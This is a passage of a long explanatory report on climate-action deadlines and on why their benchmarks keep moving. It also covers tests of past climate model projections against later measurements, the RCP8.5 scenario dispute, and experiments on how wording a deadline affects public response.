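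The upper end of that range reappears in a memorandum that about twenty Nobel laureates signed in May 2009, after a symposium that Prince Charles hosted at St James's Palace in London. They called for global emissions to peak by 2015 and fall to half their 1990 level by 2050, to limit warming to 2°C. The 2015 deadline was too early, since UNEP's latest scenario for staying below 2°C starts its cuts in 2025 and still has a 66% chance of limiting peak warming to 1.9°C. However, peaking after 2015 requires steeper cuts than the gentle decline the laureates proposed.

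The two deadlines for 2020 concerned the stricter limit of 1.5°C. In its Emissions Gap Report for 2016, UNEP noted that emissions peaked before 2020 in every available scenario for 1.5°C, and it called stronger action before then probably the last chance to keep that option open. Carbon Brief reported that only three years remained to save the target. The next year Figueres, who had run the climate convention's secretariat during the Paris negotiations, published an essay in *Nature* with several co-authors and more than 60 co-signatories. They wrote that if emissions rose or even stayed level after 2020, the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable". The smallest carbon budget they considered was 150 billion tonnes, about four years of emissions, so their date is consistent with the method the IPCC dropped a year later.

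They also set six milestones for 2020, which Reynolds checked in the summer of that year.

| Milestone for 2020 | Latest figure Reynolds found |
|---|---|
| Renewables supply 30% of electricity | 26.4% in 2019 |
| No new coal plants approved after 2020 | 68 gigawatts of coal capacity added in 2019, with more in the pipeline |
| $300 billion a year for decarbonising buildings and infrastructure | About $150 billion for energy efficiency |
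| Electric cars make up 15% of new sales | 2.6% in 2019 |
| $1 trillion a year in climate finance | $546 billion in 2018 |
| Green bonds worth more than $810 billion a year | About $255 billion in 2019 |

Reynolds concluded that governments and companies had not met any of the milestones he could check and were not on course to. He found some others too vague to measure, such as the demand that heavy industry publish plans. At least two milestones have since been met, both three years late. In 2023, renewables passed 30% of the world's electricity and electric cars passed 15% of new car sales.

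The 2020 deadline was close to right for the 1.5°C limit. Andy Reisinger, a climate scientist, told RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, in November 2025 that staying within the limit had still been possible in the late 2010s, but that emissions would have had to fall rapidly from 2020. His judgement also rests on models, because the effect of faster cuts in the 2020s can't be observed, but it agrees with what Figueres and her co-authors wrote beforehand. They were too pessimistic about the looser 2°C limit, for the same reason as the laureates.

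The deadline the IPCC published in April 2022 is the only one in the table that governments approved line by line. The panel found that greenhouse gas emissions peaked "between 2020 and at the latest before 2025" in pathways limiting warming to 1.5°C, and in those for 2°C that assumed immediate action. Most of the models work in five-year steps, and the pathways had cuts beginning soon after 2020, so the panel could say only that the peak came before the 2025 step. The finding did not mean that emissions could safely rise until the end of 2024, as many people thought. By the time it was published, two of the five years had passed and emissions had already recovered from the pandemic.

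Stiell gave his speech "Two years to save the world" at the London think tank Chatham House on 10 April 2024. He opened by admitting that the title might sound melodramatic. The two years were the period in which governments were due to submit new climate plans, but most listeners will have heard a claim about the planet. The plans came in slowly. According to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reproduces UNEP's summary, about two-thirds of countries have submitted them, and full implementation would cut global emissions by 11–15% from their 2025 level by 2035. UNEP's new benchmark requires 45%. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports that the plans deliver at most a third of the cuts needed.

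### How a deadline moves

Listing deadlines for different temperature limits together is part of the reason the sequence looks like one deadline that officials keep postponing, which is how critics present it. When the Paris Agreement added a 1.5°C limit to the 2°C one, the permissible emissions shrank, so moving from "2015 for 2°C" to "2020 for 1.5°C" was not a simple extension. There have also been real extensions, in five ways.

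A new method can enlarge the carbon budget, as one did in 2018 by seven years of emissions. Accepting lower odds of staying below 1.5°C also enlarges it. In 2018, accepting a 50% chance instead of 66% added 160 billion tonnes of CO2, or almost four years of emissions. Slogans leave out both the method and the odds, so a reader who hears one date from a 66% budget and a later one from a 50% budget will naturally think that somebody has changed the deadline unfairly.

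The largest change to the deadlines came from allowing temporary overshoot. Asayama and colleagues point out that a limit then has two deadlines: the date when the temperature first crosses it and the date when the temperature comes back down to it, which may be many decades later. Carbon removal makes the second date possible because removing and storing more carbon dioxide than people emit lowers the running total of emissions. Cutting emissions only slows the growth of that total, and reaching net zero stops it. Planners can include removal in a pathway before it exists, so a promise to remove carbon in the 2070s can add years to the deadline today.

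The fifth way is to change the year the cuts begin. A pathway drawn up in 2020 is no use as a guide in 2026, because nobody can cut past emissions. Modellers therefore start again from the present, and the new chart omits the missed years unless someone adds them.

Asayama and colleagues worry that solar geoengineering could be used to extend the deadline again. Reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth, for instance with particles high in the atmosphere, could hold the temperature below a limit while emissions continued, which might tempt a government under pressure to meet a deadline. The researchers compare this to borrowing time, because the carbon dioxide would still be in the air and somebody would have to keep reflecting sunlight until others removed it on a large scale. If they never did, the reflecting would have to continue indefinitely.

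### Whether the revisions hide failure

Oliver Geden of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, one of Asayama's co-authors, has argued the political side of this for more than a decade. In a 2015 comment in *Nature* he called it "scientific nonsense" to keep saying that time is running out for 2°C but that the world can still make it if it acts now. In his view, politicians want to hear that their target is still within reach, and their scientific advisers supply pathways that keep it there by assuming later generations will remove today's excess emissions. No one then has to announce that a target has failed or answer for it. The 2019 paper makes the same point about overshoot, which it says gives policymakers flexibility "to avoid the appearance of policy failure".

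Asayama and colleagues also criticise scientists for staying silent. They argue that the IPCC's special report helped to create the twelve-year slogan and that the panel should have challenged it openly. Instead it kept to its rule of policy neutrality and stayed quiet, and so seemed to agree. The criticism has some force. The panel's procedures make it hard to comment on anything outside an approved report, but correcting a misquotation of its own report is not advocacy, and individual authors such as Allen did correct it.

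People who defend the revisions reply that deadlines should change when the evidence does, and that no deadline ever marked a sudden threshold. Andrew Weaver, a climate scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, told the Associated Press that 1.5°C is not "some magical climate cliff" and that every tenth of a degree avoided means less damage (Borenstein (2026), in *Global warming will exceed 1.5-degree limit, UN says*). On this view, a missed deadline should be replaced with a new one, and the old one was still worth trying to meet.

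Each side is right about a different part of the record. Estimates of the carbon budget have moved in both directions, up by 300 billion tonnes in 2018 and down by around 100 billion since. Scientists would hardly have lowered them if they were adjusting them to spare politicians. The benchmarks based on those budgets have moved only one way, towards a higher permitted peak, a larger permitted overshoot and a later starting year. Past emissions rule out movement the other way, so this isn't evidence of bad faith, but it means readers can't tell from a benchmark alone how much governments have already lost.

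An honest revision keeps the old figure visible, and for some years UN officials did this poorly. Borenstein reports that they long maintained that warming could still be kept within 1.5°C, while experts said it could not. The change began with Secretary-General António Guterres, who called a temporary overshoot inevitable when UNEP launched its Emissions Gap Report in November 2025 (United Nations' *With Costs Falling, Investments Rising, Renewables Are ‘Rewriting the Rules’ of Energy* (2025)).

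### UNEP declares the limit lost

UNEP's *Limiting Overshoot*, published on 2 September 2026, found that the world would cross 1.5°C within the next few years, measured as a long-term average. In the most optimistic scenario, warming peaks at 1.8°C around mid-century and then declines. Inger Andersen, UNEP's executive director, wrote in the foreword that the 1.5°C goal "must now be approached from above". Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon* notes that before this report, UNEP had called staying below 1.5°C unlikely but never impossible.

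The yearly Emissions Gap Report, *The Point of Return*, followed on 21 October. UNEP concluded in it that the world had lost the chance to close the gap to 1.5°C with "no or limited" overshoot, which it defines as less than 0.1°C. It then replaced the benchmark it uses to measure governments' pledges.

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts start in | 2020 | 2025 |
| Peak warming | about 1.6°C | 1.7–1.8°C |
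| Average cut per year | 5.0% (2019–2030) | 5.7% (2025–2035) |
| Gap in 2035 between pledges and benchmark | 25 billion tonnes | 16 billion tonnes |

The pledges are the same in both columns. The gap shrinks from 25 to 16 billion tonnes a year only because the new benchmark allows 9 billion tonnes more in 2035. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London who worked on the assessment, warned the same morning against reading the drop as good news, writing that the gap had shrunk "because the benchmark has worsened".

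Geden objects to this kind of revision, but UNEP made it openly. Its chart shows the old scenario as a hatched grey band next to the new one, its summary gives both gaps, and the loss is its headline finding. UNEP can still be criticised for how it handles responsibility, because it attributes the loss to "decades of insufficient climate action" without naming who was responsible. IIASA's *Climate enters overshoot era and science and policy need to react* (2026) describes a commentary in which Rogelj and others say researchers should look back at the decisions that took the world past 1.5°C and ask who should pay for the consequences.

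The new benchmark also depends heavily on removing carbon dioxide from the air. UNEP estimates that returning to 1.5°C by 2100 would require removing about 320 billion tonnes, more than seven years of current emissions, and says it is uncertain whether this can be done. Planting trees could lower the temperature by a tenth of a degree at most, according to Borenstein's account of the September report. Eos reports that only 12 projects that capture carbon and store it underground have succeeded, and that storing enough to hold emissions at net zero might fill the known underground capacity by 2200. Rob Jackson, a climate scientist at Stanford University, told Borenstein that overshooting 1.5°C and then returning to it was absolutely the best hope and absolutely not likely.

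The odds are also weaker. UNEP gives a 66% chance of keeping peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C, but only about a 50% chance of being back at 1.5°C in 2100. At 0.45°C per thousand billion tonnes of CO2, removing 320 billion tonnes would cool the world by about 0.14°C, which is less than the 0.2–0.3°C between that peak and 1.5°C. The change in odds probably explains part of the difference, and lower methane emissions another part.

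Reactions to the September publication show how hard it is to announce a missed deadline. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) complained that UNEP had published it months late and had barely mentioned phasing out fossil fuels. UN offices described the result differently. Andersen insisted that 1.5°C was still the goal, while UNRIC's *Climate* (2026), an October article from the UN's information centre for Western Europe, said in its title that the goal was "no longer viable". Shah's *Five Facts You Need To Know From The U.N.'s Major Emissions Gap* (2026) told TIME's readers that the window to avoid overshooting had closed. UNEP's position is consistent, because the Paris Agreement asks governments to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue 1.5°C, and a peak of 1.8°C followed by a return might satisfy that, but this is hard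 to explain in a headline.

### A price for each year of delay

Rogelj expresses urgency without setting a final date. He told Borenstein that every five years governments delay cutting emissions will raise peak warming by at least 0.1°C. UNEP's October summary includes the same figure and puts five years of emissions at current levels at about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. At the carbon budget rate of 0.45°C per thousand billion tonnes, those emissions would cause 0.09°C of warming, which is nearly the same. Each year of delay therefore adds about 0.02°C.

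By the same rule, the ten years between the laureates' 2015 deadline and UNEP's new starting year of 2025 added roughly 0.2°C to the lowest peak in warming still achievable. *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), by PBL, the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, explains that reversing each 0.1°C of overshoot would mean removing about five years' worth of current carbon dioxide emissions.

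Stating the harm caused by delay has clear advantages over setting a deadline. An estimate specifies the harm and its size, which Brown, Pachauri and the campaigners of 2018 did not. It also cannot expire, so missing one date gives a government no reason to stop. Researchers can state harms other than warming in the same form. Nauels and colleagues, for example, estimate that continuing emissions from 2020 to 2030 commits the world to about 8 more centimetres of sea level rise by 2300. However, 0.02°C sounds negligible, and a smooth rate leaves out tipping points, where one tenth of a degree can do far more damage than the one before.

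UNEP's September report does not state 2030 as a new cut-off, but its figures imply one. According to Eos, the report identifies 1.8°C as the highest peak from which a return to 1.5°C this century remains realistic, and above it the return "becomes increasingly challenging". The best available scenarios already peak at 1.7–1.8°C. Reisinger told RNZ that waiting another five years would put the very best ones at 1.8°C, and five years from his interview is 2030.

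The older language has also returned. In 2023 the IPCC wrote of "a rapidly closing window of opportunity" to secure a liveable future. UNEP released *The Point of Return* nineteen days before COP31, this year's UN climate conference, was due to open in Antalya, Turkey. The report warned governments that without stringent cuts from 2025 the lowest overshoot pathways "will also slip away", but 2025 had already passed when it was published.

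## Tests of climate model projections against later measurements

Every deadline for action depends on an estimate of how much the world will warm for a given amount of emissions. Scientists get much of that estimate from climate models, which are sets of equations describing how the atmosphere and oceans absorb, move and lose heat. Modellers began publishing calculations of future warming around 1970, so researchers can now compare projections from the time of Brown's interview, and some much older ones, with later thermometer and satellite measurements.

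### Seventeen projections of temperature

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, made the broadest comparison. They searched for papers published before the early 1990s that gave a series of future global temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels it was based on. Eleven papers containing 14 projections qualified. They added the main projections from the IPCC's first three reports but excluded the fourth, from 2007, because ten years of data were too few to judge it. Unlike a critic's list of failures, their collection included projections whether or not they had turned out well.

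The tests counted only the years after each projection appeared. Modellers often adjust the uncertain parts of a model until it reproduces past temperatures, so a good match with the past is weak evidence that the model can predict future ones.

They first compared the projected rate of warming with the measured rate up to 2017. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the measurements, four showed too much warming and three too little. A projection counted as consistent if the 95% range for the difference between the two rates included zero, so one with wide uncertainties could qualify without being close to the measured rate.

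A projection can miss in this comparison because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases, or because the modeller guessed wrongly how much gas people would emit. The second comparison separates these errors by using forcing, the heating effect of gases and other influences, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much each model warmed for a given increase in forcing, and did the same for the real world:

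warming when carbon dioxide doubles ≈ 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

The comparison divides the change in temperature by the change in forcing, then multiplies by 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. If temperature rises by 0.5°C while forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre, the result is 1.85°C. A projection that assumed too much coal burning overestimates both forcing and warming, but the ratio between them can still be right. On this comparison, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the measurements.

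The adjustment for forcing improves the scores of some failed projections, but it also lowers those of some successful ones. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming that the temperature never changes. The average was 0.69 both for warming over time and for warming per unit of forcing. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection scored 0.91 on the first measure but only 0.41 on the second, because two errors nearly cancelled in his projection of warming over time. Like other early modellers, he left out the ocean's slow uptake of heat, which made his model warm too readily, but he also left out every gas except carbon dioxide, which gave it too little forcing.

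The 17 projections provide fewer than 17 independent pieces of evidence, because three come from one 1988 model, run under different assumptions, and all are tested against the same observed warming.

### Hansen's 1988 projection, worked through

On 23 June 1988, a year before Brown's interview, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that the greenhouse effect had arrived. That summer his group published projections for three scenarios. Scenario A had fast-growing emissions, scenario C had drastic cuts, and the group called scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three".

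Scenario B projected about 54% more warming than followed. Its forcing rose 27% faster than the best estimate of what happened, mainly because Hansen's group expected more methane and more halocarbons, a family that includes the ozone-damaging gases that governments were starting to phase out under the Montreal Protocol. The total error is the product of the two parts:

projected ÷ measured warming = (projected ÷ measured forcing) × (projected ÷ measured warming per unit of forcing)

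For scenario B, 1.54 = 1.27 × 1.21. The same calculation can be done roughly for scenario A and the IPCC's 1990 projection using the skill scores.

| Projection | Warming, projected ÷ measured | Forcing, projected ÷ measured | Warming per unit of forcing, projected ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen, scenario A | about 1.6 | 1.97 | about 0.8 |
| Hansen, scenario B | 1.54 | 1.27 | 1.21 |
| IPCC 1990 | about 1.4 | 1.55 | about 0.9 |

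A little over half of scenario B's error came from its assumed emissions, and the rest from the model or the comparison. Part of the rest is an artefact, because models report air temperature everywhere while the measured records use water temperature over the oceans, and water warms more slowly than air. Correcting for this lowers 1.21 to about 1.13. Hansen's model was also too sensitive, warming by about 4.2°C in the long run when carbon dioxide doubled, compared with the IPCC's current best estimate of 3°C.

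The table also shows a weakness in the second comparison. Scenarios A and B came from the same model, yet one appears to warm too little per unit of forcing and the other too much. When forcing rises very fast, ocean warming lags behind and the ratio of warming to forcing falls. In scenario C, forcing levelled off after 2000 while the ocean was still catching up, so the ratio was too high and the projection failed. The method works best when the assumed emissions are fairly close to the real ones.

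In *30 years after Hansen's testimony*, Gavin Schmidt (2018) wrote that the projections had "stood up remarkably well". Schmidt directs the institute where Hansen built the model and co-authored the 2020 test, though RealClimate (2019), the site where he writes, points readers to the data and code so that anyone can repeat the test. His praise fits the model's physics better than its temperature forecast, because anyone who took scenario B as a prediction in 1988 would have expected about 50% more warming than occurred.

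### The IPCC's first report and Manabe's map

The IPCC's first assessment, published the year after Brown's interview, gave a best estimate of 1.1°C of warming between 1990 and 2030 if emissions continued without new policies. David Frame and Dáithí Stone checked this estimate in 2012, about halfway through the period. According to The Conversation's *20 years on, climate change predictions have come true*, the estimate implied about 0.55°C of warming by 2010, and the world had warmed by about 0.39°C.

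Frame and Stone judged the prediction accurate so far, and thought this remarkable because the IPCC had left out several influences on climate, such as volcanic eruptions. They attributed the accuracy to greenhouse gases outweighing the other influences over twenty years. Their judgment is generous, because the observed warming of 0.39°C in two decades, or about 0.2°C per decade, is at the very bottom of the IPCC's range of 0.2–0.5°C per decade. Fifteen more years of data give a similar result. The world warmed by about 0.7°C between the five years around 1989 and the five years around 2023, while the IPCC's rate gives 0.94°C, about a third too much. The 1990 report was right about the direction and rough size of the warming, but it assumed faster growth in greenhouse gases than occurred.

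Myles Allen tested a forecast made in 1999 from data collected before 1996. According to the Oxford Martin School's *It's time we sorted out climate 'blips'*, the forecast was 0.25°C of warming between the decade ending in 1996 and the decade ending in 2012, which matched the measured warming. Sceptics had cited the slow warming of the 2000s as proof that this forecast had failed. Comparing whole decades removed most of the short-term noise they relied on.

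A single global average can be right by luck, as Mitchell's was, but a map of warming is harder to get right by accident because errors in one region don't cancel errors in another. In December 1989, Ronald Stouffer, Syukuro Manabe and Kirk Bryan published a projection of where the world would warm most, using one of the first models to combine a moving ocean with the atmosphere. In *Assessing temperature pattern projections made in 1989*, Stouffer and Manabe (2017) compared that projection with the measured temperature difference between 1961–1990 and 1991–2015.

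The model projected most of the warming in the northern hemisphere, extending over North America, Europe and Asia, with much less around Antarctica, where the ocean mixes heat downwards. The measurements showed the same broad pattern. The Independent reports that the two scientists had not expected the model to be so accurate. They were assessing their own projection, and they tested only the pattern, because the 1989 calculation used a carbon dioxide increase of 1% a year, about twice the actual rate. Even so, the pattern was a distinctive prediction when they published it. Manabe later shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on climate models.

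### Sea level: a good total from wrong parts

The IPCC published its second assessment in 1996, when satellites had only just begun to measure the height of the oceans, so it could not have fitted its projection to the satellite record. Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues compared the projection with that record in 2025. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* reports that the IPCC's most likely figure for the next thirty years was a rise of almost 8 centimetres, and the sea rose by 9. The projection was about 1 centimetre too low overall, but it underestimated the contribution of ice loss from Greenland and Antarctica by more than 2 centimetres, so the IPCC must have overestimated the other causes of sea-level rise by at least 1 centimetre.

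*Improved closure of the global mean sea level budget* estimates that the expansion of warming water caused 43% of the rise in sea level from 1993 to 2023, mountain glaciers 19%, and the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets together 30%.

| Source of sea-level rise over 30 years | Projected in 1996 | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets | under 1 cm | about 3 cm |
| Everything else, mainly warming water and glaciers | 7 cm or more | about 6 cm |
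| Total | almost 8 cm | 9 cm |

The same study puts the average rise at 3.4 millimetres a year, or about 10 centimetres in thirty years, which would make the IPCC's total underestimate nearer 2 centimetres.

A coastal engineer in 1996 mainly needed an accurate total for sea level rise, but projections to 2100 depend more on getting each contribution right, because the contributions will grow at different rates. Tulane's researchers explain that scientists in the 1990s knew little about how warm seawater could destabilise parts of the Antarctic ice sheet from below, and that Greenland's ice has flowed into the sea faster than those scientists foresaw. Modellers have since added more of these processes, but Carbon Brief notes that the IPCC still could not rule out a rise above its projected range in its latest assessment, because of "deep uncertainty" about the ice sheets.

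Inside Climate News' *Trump Takes His 'Green Energy Scam' Talk to the UN* cited this comparison and the 2020 temperature test against President Trump's claim that all the UN's climate predictions were wrong. These results refute the claim, although only three of the 17 temperature projections came from the IPCC. Some predictions, such as Tolba's, did fail.

### The "no change" benchmark

Two forecasting specialists, Kesten Green of Monash University in Australia and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, criticized how the projections were made. They had worked on a checklist of 140 principles for good forecasts, drawn largely from research on business and economics. In *Global Warming* (2007), they applied it to the chapter on climate models in the IPCC's fourth assessment. They found enough information to rate 89 of the principles and judged that the IPCC had violated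 72. They concluded that claims of future warming had "no more credence than saying that it will get colder".

The two auditors each read the chapter and then spent about an hour scoring it against forecasting principles on a scale from –2 to +2. Their average scores were nearly identical, –1.37 and –1.35, but both had helped develop the scoring software, and nobody else accepted their invitation to repeat the audit. Many of the principles concern presentation or procedure, such as whether a forecaster lists the selection criteria before choosing a method, and violating one of these doesn't make a temperature projection wrong.

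Green and Armstrong also argue that a climate model only turns its builders' opinions into mathematics, and that experts' opinions are a poor basis for forecasting complex, uncertain matters. If models contained nothing but physics, they say, all models would agree. Modellers do have to approximate clouds and other processes too small to calculate directly, which accounts for much of the disagreement. But physics also constrains the results, and later measurements can show whether it constrains them enough. Green and Armstrong were right that the IPCC's chapter did not report how long-range projections had performed on data the modellers had not yet seen. They quote the climatologist Roger Pielke Sr.'s complaint that a model is no use if people must wait fifty years to check it. By 2020, modellers could check projections made almost fifty years earlier.

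In *Validity of Climate Change Forecasting for Public Policy Decision Making*, Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009) proposed a rival forecast that future temperatures will be the same as today's. This is a sensible benchmark because a complicated method is useful only if it does better, and weather forecasters use similar checks. Green and his colleagues used each year's temperature from 1850 to 2007 to forecast the years after it, and found an average error of 0.18°C after twenty years and 0.24°C after fifty. They thought these errors were so small that a better method could improve little on them.

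Green and colleagues also tested the IPCC's rate of 0.03°C a year against the benchmark. For 1992 to 2008, the IPCC's errors were 2% smaller than the benchmark's when the forecasts started only from 1991, and 16% smaller when they started from each year in turn. Against a satellite record, the IPCC's errors were nearly twice the benchmark's in the first version of the test and 5% smaller in the second. Seventeen years were too few to show which method was more accurate. For a longer test, Green and colleagues applied the same rate to the period from 1851 to 1975, and its errors were more than seven times the benchmark's.

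That longer test has a basic flaw, because the IPCC's rate of 0.03°C a year assumed fast-growing emissions after 1990. Carbon dioxide rose by roughly 45 parts per million between 1850 and 1975, and by about twice as much in the fifty years since.

Between the five years around 1989 and the five years around 2023, the world warmed by 0.7°C, so the "no change" forecast was too low by that amount. The IPCC's rate of 0.03°C a year gives 1.02°C, which is too high by about 0.3°C. That is a large error, but less than half that of the "no change" forecast. Skill scores make the same comparison more systematically, with zero meaning no better than "no change". All 17 projections scored above zero for warming over time. The lowest score was 0.19, for a 1971 paper by Rasool and Schneider.

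Green and colleagues also forecast that every year for the rest of the century would be within 0.5°C of 2008. In NASA's record, 2023 was about 0.6°C warmer than 2008, and 2024 about 0.7°C warmer. The forecast failed in the fifteenth of the ninety-two years it covered. It was more likely to fail because 2008 was a cool year, but starting from the much warmer 2010 would have delayed the failure by only one year.

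An earlier forecast of no change had done no better. In 1978 the US National Defense University published a survey of climate experts, based mainly on 19 replies. Its conclusion was that the next twenty years would probably resemble the past, but the world then warmed by about 0.3°C. Green and Armstrong criticised the survey for presenting scientists' opinions as a forecast, although its conclusion was close to their own benchmark.

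Extending the recent temperature trend in a straight line is a harder benchmark for models to beat than assuming no change. Warming was fairly steady from the 1970s to the 2010s, so for projections made after about 1990 a straight line would have done nearly as well as a model. The models of the 1970s are more impressive because their builders had no warming trend to extend, and many scientists then thought the world had been cooling for decades.

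### Models that ran hot

The 17 projections all date from 2001 or earlier, so their success doesn't show that every later model is reliable. Around 2019, several research centres released new models that projected much more warming than older ones. Roughly a fifth of that generation gave more than 5°C of long-term warming for doubled carbon dioxide, above the IPCC's very likely range. Some of these also simulated faster warming over recent decades than was observed.

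Two of the scientists behind the favourable 2020 test, Hausfather and Schmidt, joined three colleagues in a 2022 comment in *Nature* that asked researchers to recognise the "hot model" problem. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC had already stopped treating every model as equally credible and had used measured warming to narrow its projections. Many researchers studying the effects of climate change still averaged the hot models with the rest. Critics are right that a projection taken from an unfiltered set of recent models may be too high. How much too high is less certain than it was in 2022. Detlef van Vuuren, a climate researcher at Utrecht University who helped lead the design of both the old and the new emissions scenarios, told FactCheck.org that in the past few years temperatures had risen "much faster than in our scenarios", which some research takes as a sign that the climate is more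 sensitive than scientists had thought.

### RCP8.5 and its retirement

Assumed emissions caused more than half of the error in Hansen's scenario B and all of the excess warming in the IPCC's 1990 projection. They are also central to the dispute about RCP8.5, a scenario of heavy coal use named for the forcing it reaches in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. Researchers selected it in 2007 to represent about the 90th percentile of scenarios without climate policy, and published a description of it in 2011. It looked less extreme then than it does now because, according to Carbon Brief, carbon dioxide emissions had grown by 30% in the previous decade and coal use by almost 50%. Emissions roughly followed the RCP8.5 path for a few years, then flattened, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5, a middle scenario.

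Critics objected that RCP8.5 needed a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which a 2017 paper called "exceptionally unlikely". They also objected that many researchers described it as "business as usual", so results for an extreme case reached the public as the expected future. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *RCP8.5* argues that the scenario and its successor, SSP5-8.5, underpinned tens of thousands of studies and misinformed costly regulations. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. has made this argument for years. In *Media Coverage (or not) of RCP8.5 RIP* (2026), he counted more than 2,600 studies published in the early months of 2026 that used the high-end scenarios.

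The 2,600 studies in the count aren't necessarily wrong, because researchers often run a high scenario beside a moderate one, and some dangers appear only at high levels of warming. But a study that used RCP8.5 alone to date some harm has probably put the date too early. Hausfather partly agrees, and told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there was "a reasonable criticism" of how people had used the scenario.

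In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues published seven new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. They wrote that the highest emission levels had "become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and recent emissions. The new high scenario leads to about 3.3°C of warming in 2100, compared with 4.4°C for SSP5-8.5. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the scenario researchers' own consortium, adds that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 if the climate proves more sensitive than expected.

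President Trump presented this in May as an admission that the projections had been wrong. Van Vuuren compared the scenarios to a driver's estimates of arrival time. At the start the driver allows for a traffic jam, and the range of likely arrival times narrows as the trip goes on. Dropping the jam from the estimate halfway through does not mean it was a mistake to consider it. The range of scenarios has narrowed at the low end too, because warming peaks at about 1.7°C in the most optimistic new scenario.

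Scenario researchers differ on whether RCP8.5 was ever plausible. Chris Smith, who co-wrote the paper, told Carbon Brief that it was plausible in 2010 and that people had since made it implausible by bending the curve of emissions. Hausfather, Peters and Forster concede in *On the death of RCP8.5* that a tripling of emissions by 2100 may never have been very plausible, although they think a doubling was. If they are right, the critics had a good case from the beginning, and cheap solar power and climate policy deserve credit only for ruling out a doubling.

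Trump's claim confuses the two parts of a projection, the assumed emissions and the warming they would cause. The new paper changes the emissions assumptions but does not settle how much the climate warms in response. The 4.3°C that the IPCC calculated from RCP8.5 remains a reasonable estimate of the warming from such emissions.

### Beyond smooth global averages

These tests cover global temperature, the broad geographic pattern of warming and average sea level. All three change gradually and respond to the total heat the planet has gained, which makes them the easiest parts of the climate to project. Local changes are harder to project. Dangendorf points out that sea level rises at very different rates from place to place, and a town planning a sea wall needs the local figure.

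The tests also do not show that scientists can foresee an abrupt change. Some models of the 1970s treated the Earth as little more than a single column of air with a temperature at the bottom, so they could not have simulated the collapse of an ice sheet. Their success in a period of gradual warming gives almost no information about whether a threshold lies ahead or when the world would cross it. The IPCC's largest error in 1996 was also about the ice sheets.

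One of Green and Armstrong's arguments still holds, although their benchmark failed. They argued that a government needs reliable forecasts of temperature, of how temperature change will affect people and other living things, and of what each policy would achieve. Modellers have met much of the first requirement. The second covers most of what UN officials have warned about, including lost nations, refugees and failed harvests, and none of the 17 projections covered these effects.

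## What deadlines do to the people who hear them

UN officials put dates on warnings because they expect a date to make people act. Critics of the "12 years" slogan, including some scientists who wrote the 2018 report it came from, feared that it would make people despair and give up. Asayama and colleagues feared that people would stop trusting scientists once the date passed without a sudden disaster. Researchers have directly tested whether deadlines cause despair, but the evidence on lost trust comes mostly from other fields, such as pandemics and storm warnings.

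### An article with a deadline and an article refuting it

Patrice Kohl of the University of Central Florida and Neil Stenhouse of the Organizing Empowerment Project randomly assigned more than 1,000 people from a US online panel to three groups. One group read a news article that gave a deadline for meaningful action on climate change, another read an article that mentioned the deadline and then refuted it, and the control group read nothing. The University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action* describes the results, which appeared in *Environmental Communication* in 2021.

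Compared with the control group, people who read the deadline article saw climate change as a more serious threat and were more willing to make it a government priority. They also felt more able to do something about it, both individually and with others. The refutation also made people feel more able to act, but it did not raise support for political action above the control group's.

These results do not prove that the deadline article worked better than the refutation. The researchers compared each article with the control group, and one comparison can reach statistical significance while another narrowly misses it. The control group read nothing, so part of the effect may come from reading any article about climate change. If the groups were about equal in size, each had some 330 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, but a smaller rise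 in despair could have gone unnoticed. Participants read one article in an online survey, so the results don't establish what years of hearing the same slogan would do.

Kohl thinks the refutation may have encouraged readers with its message that action at any time makes a difference. Officials can still give that message after a deadline has passed, so the refutation is of practical interest now that UNEP has announced that the world will pass 1.5°C.

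### "By 2046" and "within 20 years"

Özlem Tetik of King's Business School and David Faro of London Business School studied how best to word a date. In 2026, an official can warn of "water shortages by 2046" or "water shortages within 20 years" and mean the same thing. The example comes from King's College London's *Is that the time?* (2026), which announced their article in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in July. In an earlier conference paper, *Temporal Frames of Environmental Threats* (2025), Tetik and Faro found that 93% of the climate news articles they examined from the past 24 years used the calendar date. They then compared the two wordings in a series of experiments.

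| Participants | Message | Outcome | Calendar date | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | The Amazon will become savannah by 2064, or in 41 years | How long the wait feels (1 = very short, 7 = very long) | 2.46 | 2.17 |
| 410 | Andean bears will be extinct by 2063, or within 40 years | The same scale | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| 23,035 users of a news app | 700 million people will be displaced due to drought by 2030, or in 7 years | Clicked on the notification | 1.9% | 2.5% |
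| 295 | Andean bears will be extinct by 2062, or the same in years left | Chose a charity for the bears over one for sea turtles | 41% | 54% |

Earlier researchers had found the reverse for money that people expect to receive, which seems further off when they hear "in five months" than when they hear the name of the month. Tetik and Faro tested this by asking 201 people to imagine either receiving or paying $3,500. The first group's answers matched the earlier finding, but 62% of the second group said that "in five months" felt sooner. The effect also nearly vanished when participants read that the bears would have a healthy population in 2063. Tetik and Faro conclude that a countdown makes a threat feel closer because people sense time running out.

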